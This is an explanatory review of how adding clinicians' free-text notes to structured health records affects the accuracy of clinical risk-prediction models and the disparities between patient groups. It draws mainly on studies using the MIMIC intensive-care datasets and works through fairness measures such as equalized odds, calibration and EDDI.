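# Clinical notes combined with structured health records: effects on prediction accuracy and on disparities between patient groups

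## Patient records, prediction models and measures of fairness

A clinical prediction model uses information already in a patient's record to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have an event such as death in hospital. Many of these models use only the coded and numeric parts of the record. Researchers increasingly add the free text that clinicians write, creating combined models that papers often call multimodal. Adding text raises questions about accuracy (how much the predictions improve) and fairness (whether patients of every race, sex and social position share in the improvement).

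### Structured records and clinical notes

The structured record holds diagnoses, drugs, laboratory values and vital signs as codes and numbers, usually in chronological order. Much of it is recorded without anyone writing prose. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per admission to the intensive care units of one Boston hospital. Trained staff at the same hospital, however, assign diagnosis codes after reading clinicians' signed notes, according to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023). Part of the structured record therefore already summarizes the notes, so a study that gives those codes to both of its models, one with notes and one without, will understate how much information the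 notes contain.

A clinical note is free text written by a clinician. Hospitals have had electronic forms for decades, but clinicians still write prose to communicate with one another, inform patients and document plans of care (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV-Note*). According to PhysioNet's *Notes* (2011), a guide to an earlier release of the Boston data, nurses summarise the events of their shift, and the physician responsible for the patient dictates a discharge summary of the whole stay. Physicians also write progress notes during the stay. Radiologists report on images under fixed headings for the reason for the study, the earlier images used for comparison, the findings and the conclusions. Social workers, dietitians, pharmacists and respiratory therapists also write notes.

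These notes differ as much in when they are written as in who writes them. A model that predicts death on the second day can use a nursing note from the first night, but not a discharge summary, which has yet to be written and may state that the patient died. *Unstructured clinical notes within the 24 hours since admission* left discharge summaries out of its mortality models for that reason. The text of a note also doesn't always reflect a clinician's considered judgment. Clinicians generate echocardiogram reports from templates, and MIMIC's documentation warns that some reports describe the same condition as both mild and severe because nobody deleted the unused line.

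### From a patient's history to a risk score

A risk model turns a patient's history into a score between 0 and 1. Its developers first choose the outcome to predict and when to predict it. Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*, used a standard task in which the model predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data from an intensive care stay. Training uses past patients with known outcomes to adjust the model's weights until high scores go mostly to patients who had the event. The model then uses the same weights to score new patients. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, distinguish such prognostic models, which predict future events, from diagnostic models, which estimate whether a disease is present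 now.

A risk score changes care only when someone acts on it, usually once it reaches a threshold. UTICalc, the calculator that Anderson and colleagues studied, estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish children under two and recommends a urine sample by catheter if the risk is at least 2 percent. At that threshold, its first version identified about 95 percent of infected children but also recommended the catheter for about 65 percent of uninfected children. A higher threshold would spare more children the procedure but miss more infections.

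### The MIMIC datasets

Most of the evidence on notes and group disparities comes from two public datasets, both named MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) and both from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adult patients and 53,423 of their intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012. The patient died in hospital in 11.5 percent of the adult admissions. The dataset includes 2,083,180 notes, written by nearly every kind of author.

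MIMIC-IV's data begin in 2008. The version described in the 2023 paper has 73,181 intensive care stays, and the 2024 release by Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), *MIMIC-IV*, extends to 2022 and has 94,458. Its text consists of 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports, with no nursing or progress notes, so studies of nursing notes must use the older dataset. The curators also deleted the Social History section from every discharge summary to protect patients' identities. Findings about MIMIC-IV notes are therefore based on text that lacks the section most likely to describe a patient's circumstances.

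MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap from 2008 to 2012, and researchers cannot match patients across them. Finding the same result in both datasets is therefore weaker confirmation than finding it at two different hospitals would be. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, adds that a teaching hospital may differ from other hospitals in its patients and quality of care, and recommends testing any model on data from the place that will use it.

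Group comparisons also depend on how the hospital recorded race, sex and insurance. Race and insurance come from its admission records. MIMIC's documentation describes the MIMIC-III field as the patient's stated ethnicity, but another page notes that the value sometimes changes between one patient's admissions. MIMIC-IV combines race and ethnicity in a single field. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* found 33 different entries in that field and sorted them by their first word into White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other. Random errors in such a field mix the groups together and make a real disparity look smaller, while systematic errors can make it look smaller or larger.

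The sex field is no clearer. MIMIC's *patients table* defines it as genotypical sex, but the data paper calls it administrative gender, which *Sex Trouble* (2022) explains as whatever sex or gender a hospital records for purposes such as billing. Barlas notes that the hospital is unlikely to have genetically tested every patient, and finds nothing in the documentation about whether the entry came from an identity card, a form or a clerk's impression. The field allows only two values, so an audit cannot examine transgender or intersex patients. Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* counts 191,984 female and 172,643 male patients, which together make up the entire dataset.

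Many studies use insurance type as a rough proxy for income. *Peeking into a black box* explains that Medicaid covers people with very low incomes, while Medicare covers anyone over 65 and people with certain disabilities. A gap between Medicare and privately insured patients may therefore be due as much to age as to income. Until the 2024 expansion, MIMIC-IV's only insurance categories were Medicare, Medicaid and "Other", and "Other" accounted for 47.2 percent of intensive care stays.

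Measures of fairness are less reliable when groups are small. In the mortality task of Chen and colleagues, the test data had 2,282 White patients, 285 Black, 107 Hispanic and 60 Asian. If Asian patients died at the training data's rate of 13.1 percent, about eight of them died, and detecting one more death would raise the share of deaths the model detected in that group by more than twelve percentage points.

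### Measures of accuracy

Let Y be the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), S the model's score, Ŷ the alert (1 if S reaches the threshold) and A the patient's group. Two rates describe the alerts at a given threshold:

- True positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall: TPR = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the share of events that the model catches.
- False positive rate: FPR = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), the share of patients without the event who get an alert anyway.

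Lowering the threshold can only raise or preserve both. The curve of TPR against FPR over all thresholds is the receiver operating characteristic, and the area under it, AUROC, summarises the model without a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it (ties count half):

AUROC = Pr(S₁ > S₀) + ½ Pr(S₁ = S₀)

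where S₁ and S₀ are the scores of the two patients. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

When events are rare, AUROC can make a model look better than it is, because a small false positive rate among a large number of healthy patients still produces many false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) reflects these false alarms because the curve plots precision, Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the share of alerts that are right, against the true positive rate. Random scores give an AUPRC close to the share of patients who have the event, so the same value can be poor for a common outcome and good for a rare one. On the mortality task, Chen and colleagues list an earlier model without text at an AUROC of 0.862 and an AUPRC of 0.515. That AUPRC is about four times the chance level of roughly 0.13.

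Neither area checks whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. That is calibration: among patients with a score of 0.2, about 20 percent should have the event. Within every group the condition is

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and group a.

Halving every score in one group would not change that group's AUROC, but it would make its calibration much worse. If all groups shared the same alert threshold, that group would also receive fewer alerts.

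### Measures of fairness, and why they conflict

A group disparity is a difference between patient groups in error rates, in calibration or in the rate of alerts. Demographic parity asks only about alerts, and requires the same rate in every group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds compares patients who had the same outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

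Equalized odds requires true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. Some studies check only for equal true positive rates, a weaker condition called equal opportunity. Others use summary indices such as the Error Distribution Disparity Index (EDDI), which measures how far each group's error rate is from the overall rate.

These conditions can all hold together when the outcome is equally common in every group. When it is not, a useful but imperfect model cannot meet all of them. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, so that equalized odds holds. The event occurs in 200 patients in group A and 100 in group B.

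| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| False alarms | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 |
| Alerts in total | 240 | 170 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 47% |

Demographic parity fails because 24 percent of group A and 17 percent of group B get an alert. If p is the share of a group that has the event, the group's alert rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). The alert rates of two groups with equal error rates therefore differ by (TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B), which is zero only if the event is equally common in both or the alerts are no better than chance. Equalizing the alert rates would mean withholding alerts from patients in group A who need them or adding needless ones in group B. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* found marked differences in admission rates across race, ethnicity and gender, and rejects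 demographic parity for this reason.

Calibration collides with equalized odds too. Imagine scores that satisfy equalized odds at every threshold. Patients with the event then have the same average score m₁ in both groups, and patients without it the same average m₀. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to p, so p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = m₀ / (1 − m₁)

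The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, with m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, where the fraction is undefined.

Whether a model counts as fair therefore depends on the measure used. In *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022) reviewed 12 studies of racial bias and found that nine relied on a single measure, which varied from study to study. Equalized odds is useful in practice because it directly compares missed events and false alarms between groups. But it treats the recorded outcome as true, so it cannot detect label bias, meaning unequal treatment or diagnosis reflected in that outcome.

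Equal error rates also need not mean equal benefit. When the developers of UTICalc replaced race with two clinical predictors, the gap in true positive rates between Black and other children narrowed significantly. Anderson and colleagues then used a decision tree of tests, treatments and costs to estimate the effects of the recommendations, and found no significant change in the difference in expected outcomes between the groups. The estimated difference did shrink, from 0.015 to 0.007 on their scale, and they based the values of outcomes on monetary costs. Their result is better evidence that fairer error rates don't guarantee fairer outcomes than that the revision failed to help patients.

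### Three questions about one gap

Suppose two groups of patients have 100 events each. A model that uses only the structured record correctly predicts 60 of the events in group A and 50 in group B. A model that also uses clinical notes correctly predicts 80 in group A and 60 in group B.

| | Structured model | Combined model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, events caught | 60 | 80 | +20 |
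| Group B, events caught | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Gap, in percentage points | 10 | 20 | +10 |

Adding notes improves results for each group, but it also doubles the gap between them. In group B, the worst-served group, ten more patients get a warning. Someone who reports only the gap will conclude that notes made the model less fair, while someone who reports only group B's result will conclude that notes helped the patients who most needed help, even though both report correct numbers.

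Conversely, a smaller gap is an improvement for patients only if someone's care gets better. A combined model that caught 50 events in each group would close the gap completely, but it would do so by missing ten patients in group A whom the structured model had found, and group B would gain nothing.

True positive rates do not count false alarms. If the combined model reached 80 and 60 percent by sending alerts for far more patients, the structured model might have done as well with a lower threshold. A fair comparison holds the false positive rate or the total number of alerts constant. The original ten-point gap could also be due to chance, because its standard error is about seven points with 100 events per group.

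### Proxies and added recoverability

A model can still infer race after race is removed from its inputs, because other features can act as proxies. A proxy is a feature that is not itself a protected attribute but lets a model infer one. Researchers deliberately use insurance type as a proxy for social position, and a model can learn to do the same without anyone intending it. Clinical notes may contain many proxies, such as a mention of an interpreter or a turn of phrase.

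It does not follow that notes open a new route to unequal predictions. The structured record may already give the same information away. Recoverability measures this: it is how accurately a separate classifier can predict group membership from given data. The relevant quantity for notes is added recoverability, the rise when they join the structured record:

added recoverability = R(structured record + notes) − R(structured record)

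Here R is a measure of accuracy such as AUROC. If a classifier identifies a patient's group with an AUROC of 0.85 from notes alone, 0.88 from the structured record alone and 0.89 from both, the notes add only 0.01, despite the high AUROC from notes alone. The baseline has to consist of the fields that the prediction model receives, since including extra fields understates what the notes add and leaving some out overstates it.

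Notes create a new proxy pathway only if they reveal or transmit something that the structured record did not. Added recoverability measures only what they reveal. If race is already an input column, notes cannot make it more recoverable, but they can still transmit a clinician's doubts about a patient's honesty, and those doubts may fall more often on one group than on another. High added recoverability does not prove harm either, because a model may have access to a signal and not use it. To establish that notes cause a disparity, a study has to show that the predictions change with the signal.

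## How notes are combined with structured data, and what they add to accuracy

To use patients' notes in a model, developers must decide which notes to include, how to convert the text into numbers, and where to combine those numbers with the structured data. Each choice affects accuracy, and a careless one can make notes look far more useful than they are.

### Choosing the notes

Developers keep only the notes written before the prediction time. Ruan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction*, predicted death in hospital using data from the first 24 hours of intensive care. From MIMIC-III they took nursing, physician and radiology notes, labelled each with its type and joined them into one document per patient. Their second dataset, ZICIP, covers intensive care patients with infections at a hospital in Zigong, China, and the only notes it supplied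 were nursing notes.

Some developers also leave a gap after the last note. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 24 hours of data but included only patients with at least 30 hours on record. The six-hour gap is meant to exclude patients whose outcome was already apparent at the cut-off.

### Turning text into numbers

The simplest method counts words. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2023), in *The added value of text from Dutch general practitioner notes*, joined a year of each patient's notes into one document and gave each word a column, leaving out words that were very common or very rare. In one version the column held 1 if the word appeared and 0 if it did not. Another version used TF-IDF, which in its usual form is

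weight = (count of the word in the document) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. A word found in every document gets a weight of zero. Counts of single words ignore order, so "fever, no pneumonia" and "pneumonia, no fever" produce identical columns.

Concept extraction avoids some of these confusions. Software matches phrases to a medical vocabulary, so different wordings of one condition share a code. Seinen and colleagues added rules to detect concepts that were negated or concerned someone other than the patient. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025) used extracted concepts alone. Its notes contained 31,418 distinct concepts, and the researchers tried five ways of presenting them to a model, including grouping them into 1,232 diagnostic categories or 1,077 clusters of similar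 meaning. Concept extraction loses anything outside the vocabulary, probably including a nurse's remark that a patient "just looks worse".

Language-model encoders keep more context. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its clinical versions split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector for each token from the tokens around it. To summarize the whole text, developers commonly use a single vector, typically of 768 numbers, computed for a special token at the start. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, so it is harder to check what information the model extracted from a note.

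A newer approach instead converts the structured record into text. In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026) listed each measurement by name with its successive values, placed the clinical note underneath and trained language models on the whole sequence. For kidney transplant patients, they prompted the models with laboratory values, transplant history and the physician's assessment, then asked whether the graft would fail within 360 days.

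### Why older encoders cut long records

BERT and its clinical versions accept at most 512 tokens because they learn a separate vector for each position in the text and have none past position 512. Longer inputs also require more computation. The encoder compares every token with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons.

Patient records are much longer than a 512-token input. Those in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) ranged from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens, so the input would hold about 36 percent of the shortest record and 2 percent of the longest.

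Ruan and colleagues cut each patient's document to 512 tokens, which left out most of the text for patients with many notes. Hooman and colleagues split the notes into 512-token pieces, encoded each piece and used a small neural network to pool the results into one vector per patient. This method uses all the text, but the encoder cannot relate sentences in different pieces, and a decisive remark can have little effect on the pooled vector when there are dozens of routine pieces. ModernBERT, one of the models that Ravichandran and colleagues trained, accepts up to 8,192 tokens at once.

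### Early, joint and late fusion

Early fusion joins the inputs before any model processes them. In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) combined 627 structured features with 10,000 TF-IDF columns and trained standard classifiers on the full set. Writing the structured record into a prompt is also early fusion.

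In joint fusion, separate encoders first turn each kind of data into a vector. If X_s is the structured record and X_n the notes, then

z_s = f_s(X_s), z_n = f_n(X_n)

S = f_cls(f_fuse(z_s, z_n))

where f_s and f_n are the encoders, f_fuse merges their vectors and f_cls turns the result into the risk score S. The simplest f_fuse takes the average, (z_s + z_n)/2, or places the vectors end to end. During training, the prediction error adjusts both encoders as well as the final layers, so each encoder can learn to supply what the other lacks. Many developers freeze the text encoder to save computing and give up part of this benefit.

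Late fusion trains two complete models and merges their predictions. *Machine Learning for Personalized Prediction of Electrocardiogram (EKG) Use in Emergency Care* (Wang and Zhang, 2025) averaged the two probabilities. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging with stacking, in which another model learns how much weight to give each prediction. Among heart failure patients in Paris, averaging reached an AUROC of 0.796 and stacking reached 0.838. Stacking also beat the paper's more elaborate joint models, the best of which reached 0.815.

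Averaging separate scores from the notes and the structured data can't account for cases where a note changes what a measurement means. For example, a systolic blood pressure of 95 is alarming in most patients but harmless in one whose note describes it as usual. A joint model takes both sources as input, so it can learn to interpret the pressure in light of the note.

Ruan and colleagues used a method between joint and late fusion. Each half of their model divides its belief among death, survival and uncertainty, and Dempster's rule merges the two by multiplying the beliefs, discarding contradictory combinations and rescaling the rest. If the structured data assign 0.6 to death, 0.1 to survival and 0.3 to uncertainty, and vague notes assign 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the merged belief in death is 0.63. A plain average would be 0.40, lower than the structured data's 0.6 even though the notes contain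 almost no evidence.

### Notes that give away the outcome

Leakage occurs when a model is trained or tested on information that nobody would have at the time of prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) lists later-written notes, discharge codes and results not yet reported among the causes, and recommends using only the record as it stood when the prediction was due. In *OncoTraj* (2026), a benchmark for predicting drug resistance in lung cancer, two features drew on samples dated after the cut-off, and correcting them lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to chance. Those features came from genetic tests, but a misdated note can inflate accuracy in the same way.

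Notes filtered by date can still reveal the outcome, because clinicians write down what they expect to happen. Cho and colleagues predicted which patients would go home the day after elective spine surgery. They filtered the notes by date, yet a clinical BERT model still relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and "dc". When they masked these words and retrained the model, its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85. Their follow-up paper, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026), gives examples from notes written on the day of surgery, including "anticipate discharge tomorrow".

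Whether such a phrase counts as leakage depends on who will use the prediction. A bed manager would want the surgeon's expectation included, since it is available in time and probably right, but the surgeon would learn nothing from it. The follow-up accepts that some of the masked wording was legitimate planning. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a model predicts death as staff disconnect a ventilator after the family has decided to withdraw care. The model is detecting a decision that everyone at the bedside already knows.

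The spine surgery results need caution for two further reasons. First, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery for patients who went home the next day, but for the others they excluded only notes from the day before discharge onwards. As stated, that rule allows later notes from long stays, which no next-day patient could have. Second, the effect of masking on their combined model is unclear. After masking, three of four classifiers predicted that nobody would go home the next day, and were right 96 percent of the time. That implies a next-day discharge rate of 4 percent, compared with 22 percent in the unmasked test, so the two tests cannot have used comparable patients.

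### How much accuracy improves

The table gives the best AUROC in each study with and without notes.

| Study | Outcome | Structured record only | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | Electrocardiogram during an emergency visit | 0.772 | 0.861 |
| El Khettari and colleagues | Death within three months of leaving hospital | 0.790 | 0.838 |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Death in hospital, MIMIC-III | 0.89 | 0.93 |
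| Ravichandran and colleagues | Kidney graft failure within 360 days | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Death in hospital, MIMIC-III | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* | Intensive care transfer or death within 24 hours | 0.870 | 0.870 |

The gain was largest for Wang and Zhang because their model predicted whether a clinician would order an electrocardiogram, and the text often contained the reason for ordering one. It consisted of short descriptions of why the patient came in, and complaints such as chest pain are a standard reason to order the test. The text alone (0.823) did better than the structured data alone.

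The design of the heart failure study, which covered 2,254 hospital stays, also favours notes. The structured variables dated from admission, while clinicians wrote the notes throughout the stay and the model made its prediction at discharge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from newer information that later laboratory values could also have provided.

The two MIMIC-III studies report gains of different sizes. Ruan and colleagues gave their model only the first recorded value of each measurement and 512 tokens of text. Placing the text vector beside the structured data raised the AUROC by 0.002, and the rest of the gain came from Dempster's rule. AUPRC rose from 0.460 to 0.482. Ravichandran and colleagues used 48 hours of repeated measurements and found a larger improvement. Adding notes raised ModernBERT's AUPRC from 0.65 to 0.72. An older-style fusion model reached 0.60 on the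 same task, compared with 0.59 for measurements alone. This suggests that older methods failed to use much of the predictive information in the notes, although the study gives no confidence intervals for these differences.

Ruan and colleagues also report that adding notes improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). On MIMIC-III mortality, their best combined model scored 0.134, compared with about 0.166 for the best model without notes. Both scores are worse than the 0.104 that would result from assigning every patient a risk of 11.8 percent, the share who died. The researchers had given deaths extra weight in training, which tends to inflate predicted risks, so the combined model's lower score probably reflects less inflation and is not evidence of good calibration. They describe similar improvements in the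 Chinese data, where their best mortality model reached an AUROC of only 0.703.

The study of ward patients is the strongest evidence that notes can add nothing. The researchers trained models on 284,302 patients in Chicago and tested them on 248,055 in Wisconsin, using concepts extracted from the notes instead of the raw text. The best AUPRC with notes was 0.208, against 0.199 without, but the model with notes had a lower AUROC (0.859). The worst way of presenting the concepts cut the AUPRC to 0.158, so notes can also make a model less accurate. Recent vital signs may already contain most of what anyone can know about the next 24 hours. Because the models never received the raw text, the researchers decline to draw a strong conclusion about notes in general.

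Seinen and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the benefit of adding notes depends on the outcome being predicted, because they compared averages over several methods instead of selecting the best model. Using records from Dutch general practices, they predicted hospital readmission, a first end-of-life conversation, asthma attacks, and death after a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They trained 21 models for each outcome and tested them on held-out patients and on practices with different record software. For readmission and end-of-life conversations, models that combined notes with the structured record did better on average than models using the structured record alone, in at least one of the two tests. For asthma and COPD, the combined models did no better.

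The amount of text may explain part of the pattern. The readmission records had a median of 2,207 words and the asthma records 318, partly because the readmission records included more letters between hospitals and general practitioners. But the end-of-life and COPD records were equally short, at 430 words, so length cannot be the whole explanation. The COPD training and test data together contained only 194 deaths, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

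### Language models that read long records

Large language models can take in far more text than BERT, but prompting alone does not guarantee accurate predictions. El Khettari and colleagues prompted three small models (4 to 7 billion parameters) to predict whether each heart failure patient would die. The best F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 26 percent, compared with 48 percent for their best trained fusion model. Predicting death for every patient would have scored 20 percent, and in some settings the prompted models did this.

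In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) gave a 120-billion-parameter model up to 16,000 tokens of MIMIC-III notes in date order and asked it about later events, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. Another model determined the correct answers using only notes written after those the first model had seen. Training on 6,400 such questions raised the AUROC considerably, from 0.70 to 0.80. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 0.795 without that training, a difference too small to matter on 500 test questions. None of the models received the structured record, so the experiment did not measure how much the notes would add to it.

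Accuracy can drop sharply when records exceed the input length a model supports. In the Finnish study, which tested question answering rather than prediction, Llama-Poro-2-70B fell from 92.6 percent accuracy on the shortest quarter of records to 6.2 percent on the longest quarter, because the longest records exceeded its limit. Llama-3.1-70B fell only from 96.4 to 93.8 percent.

When a record does not fit in the model's input, developers must again choose what to leave out. Turtel and colleagues kept the most recent notes. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, found that this strategy lost the most accuracy as the relevant evidence lay further back, and that selecting relevant episodes generally worked best. They also tested question answering, so the effect on risk prediction is unknown. Structured data use up the same input space. *EHR-RAG*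 (2026) reports that coded histories covering several visits quickly exceed a language model's input limit alone, and a laboratory table takes up much more space as text in a prompt than as stored numbers. A developer who puts both sources in one prompt may have to drop old notes to fit old laboratory values.

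## What happens to group disparities when notes are added

Few studies have measured group disparities on the same prediction task with and without notes, and most of those used MIMIC data. Adding notes nearly always made the models more accurate, but its effect on the gaps between groups was less consistent. Some gaps barely changed, others widened, and in one study two measures of the same predictions moved in opposite directions.

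### Intensive care models whose gaps barely moved

Chen and colleagues made one of the earlier comparisons, on MIMIC-III, using methods that are now dated. One model processed 17 clinical measurements over time, and another processed up to 1,536 tokens of each patient's notes, starting with the most recent. A logistic regression then combined the two probabilities (late fusion by stacking). For death in hospital, the AUROC was 0.841 with notes alone, 0.862 for an earlier benchmark model without notes, and 0.886 for the combined model. AUPRC rose from 0.515 to 0.582. The size of the gain is approximate because the benchmark figures include patients who had no notes, whom Chen and colleagues excluded.

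When Chen and colleagues added notes, accuracy improved but the gap between racial groups stayed about the same. They measured the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest true positive rates among five groups. Their main example is a single outcome, disorders of lipid metabolism such as high cholesterol. They chose it because about 42 percent of the training patients had one, which makes the rates steadier. Roughly 56 of the 133 Asian patients in the test data should have the condition, compared with about eight deaths in the mortality task. But the task is retrospective, meaning that the model receives data from the whole stay and identifies conditions the patient already had, so the diagnosis may already be written in a note. The effect on the gap could be different when the model forecasts death.

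An unchanged gap in true positive rate between the best-served and worst-served groups also does not show which groups gained. The gap would stay the same if every group's rate rose by the same amount, or if those two groups swapped places.

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison on 73,181 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. They converted the first 24 hours of vital signs, chest X-rays and radiology reports into vectors, concatenated these with demographic data and trained a logistic regression on the result. Adding the reports raised the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.894 for death in hospital and from 0.841 to 0.853 for a stay of more than three days. The X-ray images added only about 0.002.

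To measure demographic parity, Yu and colleagues divided the lowest group's alert rate by the highest group's, so that 1 means equality. For equalized odds, they calculated the same kind of ratio for true positive rates and for false positive rates, and used the smaller of the two. Both measures stayed roughly level as the researchers added inputs, and they concluded that the extra data had introduced no further bias. Existing disparities remained. AUROC fell with patient age, and it was lower for Hispanic patients in predictions of death and for Asian patients in predictions of a long stay.

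The paper plots these fairness results but does not give their values, and the equalized odds measure can fail to reflect an important change. When deaths are uncommon, false positive rates are low, and a small difference between groups produces an extreme ratio. If the false positive rate is 1 percent in one group and 2 percent in another, the measure is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 even if the ratio of true positive rates falls from 0.9 to 0.6, which would mean the model had begun to miss many more deaths in one group than in the other.

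The finding also applies to radiology reports, which are unusually impersonal because they mostly describe what an image shows. A nurse's note about a difficult night or a social worker's note about a patient's housing has more room for both useful facts and the writer's attitudes.

### How the Error Distribution Disparity Index works

Hooman and colleagues included bedside notes in their model, FAME, which they designed to reduce disparities by giving more weight to the kinds of data that produce fairer predictions on their own. They compared FAME with simpler models that used fewer inputs, and the results from those simpler models provide some evidence about the effect of notes.

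Their main fairness measure is the Error Distribution Disparity Index (EDDI). For a patient group s it is

EDDI_s = (ER_s − OER) / max(OER, 1 − OER)

where ER_s is the share of predictions that are wrong in group s, and OER is the share that are wrong among all patients. A positive value means that the model makes more errors in that group than it does overall.

An attribute such as race has several groups, so researchers need a way to combine their values. The simplest is to average them over the k groups:

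EDDI = (1/k) × Σ EDDI_s

The trouble is that positive and negative values cancel. Suppose two groups of equal size have error rates of 19 percent and 1 percent. The overall rate is 10 percent, the two values are +0.10 and −0.10, and the average is zero. A model that is wrong nineteen times as often for one group as for the other would receive a perfect score. Hooman and colleagues avoid this by squaring the values before adding them:

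EDDI_S = (1/k) × √(Σ EDDI_s²)

In the example this gives 0.07. Positive and negative values do not cancel, but the index divides by k after taking the square root, so it shrinks as the number of groups grows. If every group's value is 0.10 above or below zero, the index is 0.07 for two groups and 0.045 for five. A root mean square, which divides by k before taking the root, would be 0.10 in both cases. This does not affect comparisons between models on the same groups, but an attribute with five categories will tend to look fairer than one with two.

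EDDI also counts a missed death and a false alarm as the same kind of error, so it can show a disparity even when equalized odds holds exactly. In the earlier equalized-odds example, with two groups of 1,000 patients, the model makes 120 errors in the group with 200 events and 110 in the group with 100. The combined EDDI is 0.40 percent, entirely because the event is more common in one group. FAME's score for predicting death was 0.44 percent, so differences of this size between models are hard to interpret.

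### Two measures that moved in opposite directions

Hooman and colleagues used the records of 33,721 MIMIC-III patients to predict death, a long stay and mechanical ventilation. They compared groups by ethnicity, insurance and age, and averaged the results over the three attributes. Their equalized odds gap averages the differences between groups in true positive and false positive rates. In the table, the combined model averages the vectors from each source.

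| Outcome | Inputs | AUROC | EDDI (%) | Equalized odds gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Structured data | 0.83 | 2.08 | 5.20 |
| Death | Notes | 0.93 | 0.82 | 4.80 |
| Death | Combined | 0.93 | 1.39 | 6.91 |
| Long stay | Structured data | 0.76 | 1.34 | 4.24 |
| Long stay | Notes | 0.96 | 0.66 | 4.01 |
| Long stay | Combined | 0.96 | 0.34 | 3.97 |
| Ventilation | Structured data | 0.80 | 4.72 | 8.23 |
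| Ventilation | Notes | 0.78 | 1.98 | 2.75 |
| Ventilation | Combined | 0.83 | 3.11 | 6.93 |

For predictions of death, adding notes to the structured data cut EDDI by a third but increased the equalized odds gap by a third. The two measures can move in opposite directions because only 10 percent of the patients died. If a model detects ten percentage points fewer of the deaths in one group, that group's overall error rate, which EDDI is based on, rises by only about one point, and a modest drop in false alarms can offset it. The equalized odds gap gives missed deaths as much weight as false alarms. The published figures do not show which group, if any, was worse off.

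For long stays both measures fell, although the equalized odds gap hardly changed. For ventilation both fell by more. Ventilation is an odd outcome, however, because its definition includes oxygen therapy and 90 percent of the patients met it, so the model was in effect predicting which patients needed no help with breathing.

Predictions from notes alone had lower disparities than those from structured data alone on every outcome. Hooman and colleagues report overall reductions of 56 percent in EDDI and 26 percent in the equalized odds gap. Most of the 26 percent comes from ventilation, where the gap fell by 67 percent, compared with 8 percent for death and 5 percent for long stays.

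None of these rows isolates the effect of adding text, because the combined model also received a separate set of demographic fields that the structured model lacked. Another model in the paper provides a fairer test because it leaves out those fields and appears to keep both the notes and the structured data, though the description is brief. Compared with structured data alone, it had a lower EDDI on all three outcomes. Its equalized odds gap was smaller for long stays (2.83 percent) and ventilation (2.58 percent) but slightly larger for death (5.80 percent), so the two measures still give opposite results for death without the demographic fields.

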